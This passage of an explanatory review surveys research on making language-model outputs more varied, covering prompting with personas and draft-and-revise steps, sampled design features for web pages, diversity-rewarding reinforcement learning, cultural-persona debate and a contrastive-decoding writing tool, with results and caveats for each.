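*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts with five models on 81 briefs, including an irrigation system and a way to buy train tickets online. Some prompts led the models through established design methods, such as TRIZ, which engineers use to resolve conflicting requirements. Others were short requests to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions". The prompts based on design methods all did better than plain requests. But the short prompts for wilder ideas were among the best for novelty, and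 TRIZ was the only design method that came close.

Novelty here means distance from the ideas the same model gives in response to plain requests. A prompt can therefore score well even if it pushes every answer toward the same new idea. If "be wild" turned all ten bakery pages into treasure maps, each page would be novel, but the set would be as repetitive as before. Carichon and colleagues found a similar effect when they added surprising adjectives to the briefs, which made the ideas more novel but also more alike.

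The five models' ideas also remained similar to one another and leaned heavily toward digital technology. The evidence is a chart of distances between models and another of common keywords. As in *Artificial Hivemind*, there were no human answers for comparison. All the measures were automatic, and none assessed whether an idea would work.

### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around the typicality bias in their theory. The prompt asks for several answers, say five bakery slogans, with a probability for each, and software or the user then picks one. A tuned model asked for one slogan tends to give the most typical one. But the most typical response to a request for a whole distribution of slogans is a varied list, so the same bias should narrow the answers less.

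In tests on creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. In the poem experiment described earlier, it raised the tuned model's diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level.

The prompt contains no ideas for poems, so this is good evidence that much of the variety survives preference tuning and that direct requests don't bring it out. It qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion from Olmo 3 that the narrowing is in the weights. The weights may determine which answer comes first without erasing the others. The missing third could be gone, or a better prompt might recover it.

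The method requires generating more text, since the model writes five answers and the user keeps one. That hardly matters for slogans, but five complete web pages take about five times as long to generate as one. The model also generates the stated probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer.

### Different prompts for different causes

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* distinguishes two reasons a set of ideas might be narrow. The first is that every session with a model draws on the same pooled knowledge, whereas people know different things, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places. The second is fixation, in which early ideas in a session constrain later ones.

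To counter pooled knowledge, the researchers gave each session a persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, drawn at random from a large public collection. To counter fixation, they used a different prompt, which had the model list ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before writing them out in full. They call this second method chain-of-thought prompting, though "draft and revise" describes it better.

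Each participant proposed ten fitness products, as in the task described earlier. A language model sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The table shows how many combinations 83 participants covered and how many new categories each further idea added on average. A lower figure in the last column means more fixation.

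| Source of ideas | Combinations | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, draft and revise | 184 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, draft and revise | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, personas | not given | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, personas with draft and revise | 240 | 1.07 |

Within a session, GPT-4o was no more fixated than a person, but its sessions as a group covered a narrow range because they started with similar ideas. The first ideas of two people differed on an average of 2.39 of the three dimensions, compared with 1.55 for two GPT-4o sessions. Personas raised GPT-4o's average to 2.34 but also made each session more fixated, which is why adding the revision step helped.

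Personas of ordinary people worked better than personas of famous entrepreneurs. Across 99 sessions, the ordinary personas produced 208 combinations, the same number as 99 people, while personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs produced 164. A persona seems to work by starting the model from an unusual place, and the famous entrepreneurs may be too closely associated with one another in the training data to do this well.

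The result for personas with revision may be somewhat inflated, because the revising sessions produced all ten ideas at once while the others proposed them one at a time. When the researchers had the model revise but still submit one idea at a time, the combination still produced the most varied ideas, but its lead over personas alone was smaller. The researchers also didn't measure whether the ideas were useful. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, customers were less interested in the student products that differed most from GPT-4's, so a wider range of fitness products may include more that nobody would buy.

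The ranking of the methods held up with newer models, but the range of ideas became narrower. Ten first ideas from different people covered about 14 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the outside cue evidently matters more for a more capable model.

### Drawing the design before building the page

Personas vary the starting point indirectly, while Triaridis and colleagues' Mine–Sample–Render method varies the design itself by making the choices outside the model.

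Before receiving any brief, a language model compares small batches of existing web pages and lists features they share or that set them apart, such as a fixed header or a vertical menu. It merges duplicate features, then records which ones each page has. One collection yielded 485 features across 10,000 pages.

One of the briefs asked for a training hub for a manufacturer's new employees. The page had to feel energetic and welcoming, use orange and yellow, and include all the text and pictures from a supplied document. The system handles such a brief in four steps:

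1. GPT-5.5 reads the brief and marks any listed features that it specifies, which here would concern colour.
2. A program goes through the features in random order and decides by chance whether to include each one. The chance depends on the choices so far. If *m* source pages match the most relevant earlier choices and *n* of those have the feature, its probability is (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 2).
3. The program removes anything that conflicts with the brief and adds the features from step 1.
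4. GPT-5.5 receives the finished list with the brief, text and pictures, and writes the page.

Suppose 20 source pages match the choices so far and six of them have a vertical menu. The program gives the new page a vertical menu with a probability of 7/22, or about 32%. If the model made the choice itself, it might put the menu across the top every time. For the next page, the program starts again and draws a new list.

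This method raised the effective number of GPT-5.5's ten pages from just over 2 to about 4. The gain depended on the source pages and on the model. With features from 480 more realistic pages, GPT-5.5 reached only about 3.3 for structure and 3.5 for appearance. With the same features, the pages of another model, Kimi K2.6, became more varied in structure but hardly in appearance (3.15 to 3.24).

The method also reproduces design choices that are common in its source. Plain sans-serif lettering appeared on 81% of the 10,000 source pages and in 72% of the sampled designs. Similarly, a collection of American bakery sites would give a bakery in Lagos more designs to choose from, but they would still be American designs. The 10,000 source pages were also synthetic, so more varied designs may not match the real web more closely.

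The weather reports described earlier give the clearest evidence about the cause. GPT-5-mini covered 21% of the real combinations of weather when it chose the conditions itself. Putting all 300 example reports in the prompt raised that only to 24%. When a program drew the conditions and the model only wrote them up, coverage rose to 68%. The model could describe almost any weather but couldn't choose it in realistic proportions, even with the examples in its prompt. MetaMuse's random words similarly introduce chance from outside the model.

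Personas don't always add enough variety. Triaridis and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 imitate people asking for coding help. Personas from the same public collection that had widened the range of fitness ideas reduced the model's coverage of real users' behaviour from 63% to 59%, while sampled lists of behaviours raised it to 78%. The researchers had kept only personas suited to coding, which probably made the personas more alike. A job title is also a poor guide to whether someone pastes in an error message or gives up after two attempts.

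Triaridis and colleagues checked that the web pages loaded properly but didn't measure their quality. They measured quality in a harder task, in which GPT-6 Astra built working 3D models of folding chairs. Twenty chairs built independently scored about 82 out of 100. When one agent built twenty in a row, making each different from the last, variety rose but the score fell to about 71. Chairs built from sampled features were the most varied and scored about 84. The judge was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, which may have the same biases as the builder.

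### Are prompts enough?

These results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things and used prompts for different purposes. Rewording a prompt nearly tripled one measure of variety, while the models in *IDEAFix* stayed similar to one another under every kind of prompt, and personas combined with revision outperformed people.

Rewording the prompt in the same way for everyone reliably changes the wording of the answers and makes the most common answer less frequent, but there is only weak evidence that it adds ideas. If every bakery owner adds "avoid clichés", they may all receive the same unusual page. The methods that produced clearly different ideas or layouts were personas and sampled feature lists, which differ from session to session. Prompting alone can therefore be enough to vary ideas, provided that the prompt changes between sessions.

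One user can't easily arrange this because she doesn't know what other users have asked for. The company running a website builder could do it by quietly adding a different feature list to each request. This wouldn't require retraining, which suggests that model developers aren't the only ones who can fix the problem.

None of the prompting studies shows that a wider range of answers suits users better. The chair study comes closest, but it used a model as the judge. A study still needs to have clients choose from a varied set and from an ordinary one, and compare how well the chosen designs perform.

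### Rewarding variety during training

Retraining has the advantage that users get varied answers without a special prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced DARLING, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each prompt. One score measures each answer's quality. A separate classifier judges which answers say essentially the same thing, so that a change of wording alone earns nothing. In outline, the reward is

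quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model proposes eight bakery concepts, each with a quality of 0.8, and seven are identical. The eighth differs from all the others, so its reward is 0.8. Each of the seven identical concepts differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 1/7, or about 0.11. Training then shifts probability toward the unusual concept, whereas a reward for quality alone would treat all eight equally.

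Because the method multiplies the scores, a worthless answer earns nothing, however unusual it is. But a mediocre answer can still do well. In the example, an odd concept with a quality of 0.3 would earn more than each of the seven better ones, so the method relies heavily on a quality judge that can recognise a bad idea.

In tests on open-ended writing and competition mathematics, models trained this way did better on both quality and variety than models trained for quality alone. A model can therefore get better without losing variety. Skobelev and colleagues' results also support this, since fine-tuning small models on a few thousand human answers brought them close to the human level of repetition.

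The method creates extra work for the developer, who has to train the classifier and run it throughout training. Comparing eight answers in pairs takes 28 comparisons for every prompt. Users of closed models can't apply the method themselves.

### Debate between cultural personas

More variety doesn't by itself correct a Western default. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct it with five copies of a model, each playing a person from a different region. Each copy answers a question from that person's point of view, reads the other answers and revises its own to find common ground. A final copy merges the five answers into one.

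The researchers tested this on 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, manners and daily life. Language models judged whether each answer leaned toward one culture. For GPT-4o in English, the share of answers that did not rose from 48% to 58%, averaged over eight judges. With a panel of judges that had cultural personas of their own, the share rose from 69% to 86%.

The judges disagreed so widely that the percentages themselves mean little. The share of GPT-4o's original English answers rated neutral ranged from 10% to 99%, depending on the judge. The direction of change is more reliable, because the debate raised the average in both languages for all three models tested. However, the researchers ran each test only once.

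The instructions tell the personas to turn culture-specific details into general principles, which could make an answer neutral by making it vague, without adding local substance. In an ablation with a single judge, the full method scored 80%, while a version without the round in which the personas seek common ground scored 53%. Much of the gain therefore came from the step that tones down local detail.

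Some local detail survives the debate, but the choice of detail can still rely on stereotypes. In the paper's example about food, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on their own gave answers such as hotpot and roast chicken, while the debate added mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, a maize porridge common in East Africa. The Middle Eastern persona lives in Amman and the African one in Nairobi, so each supplied a staple of its own home. One woman in Nairobi, described as valuing community and respect for elders, represents the whole of Africa.

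The method also has a limited use in design. It may help when a brief names no place and the model would otherwise assume an American one. But the owner of a bakery in Lagos doesn't want a page that balances five regions. Tan and colleagues would need people in Lagos to judge whether the debate helps there, and all their scores come from models.

### Showing users the common answer

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool meant to show users how common an answer is. It generates 12 answers to the user's prompt, finds their average embedding and collects recurring phrases. A map uses yellow to mark where answers cluster, and a slider lets the user ask for text further from that area.

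The slider works by comparing two models, one larger and one smaller. For each possible next token, the tool calculates

score = larger model's score − *λ* × smaller model's score

where *λ* is the slider's setting. Tokens that both models favour lose the most, and those tend to be the obvious ones. The tool also penalises the recurring phrases and rules out tokens that the larger model considers very unlikely. That last safeguard is essential. With the subtraction alone, the text became gibberish, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose from about 4.5 to about 54,000.

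At a strong setting, creative texts were nearly twice as far from the average answer as ordinary ones (0.50 against 0.27). Common phrases fell from 1.70 to 0.08 per text, but the tool penalises the same phrases the test counts, so a fall was almost guaranteed.

Sixteen people who regularly use AI then rated finished texts without knowing which system had written them. On a five-point scale, they rated the strong setting higher than ordinary sampling for usefulness (3.60 against 3.10) and coherence (3.92 against 3.48). It also scored higher for originality, but that difference could have been due to chance. This is one of the few tests in which people judged whether more unusual output was also useful. But the raters didn't write with the tool, so the test can't show whether a group of users would produce more varied work.

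The map was less successful. Before anyone explained it, only four of the 16 understood that the yellow area marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A bakery owner who made that mistake would steer toward the stock design. Khan and Wester recommend labelling such areas as "common". The slider needs both models' raw token scores, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide.

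Shin and colleagues propose slowing generation down instead. They argue that the push to make it effortless worsens homogenization, and that tools should add "productive friction", steps that lead people to question the default. For instance, a website builder could ask the Lagos owner what her regular customers buy before it draws anything. The students in Boussioux and colleagues' study didn't type every wish they voiced, so a well-timed question might bring out details they would otherwise leave out.

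Shin and colleagues support the idea with case studies rather than an experiment comparing sites built with and without friction. The kind of friction would probably matter. If a builder made every owner choose among the same three layouts, the owners would think harder but still end up with three kinds of page. A question about the owner's shop gives the model information that no other bakery's prompt contains.
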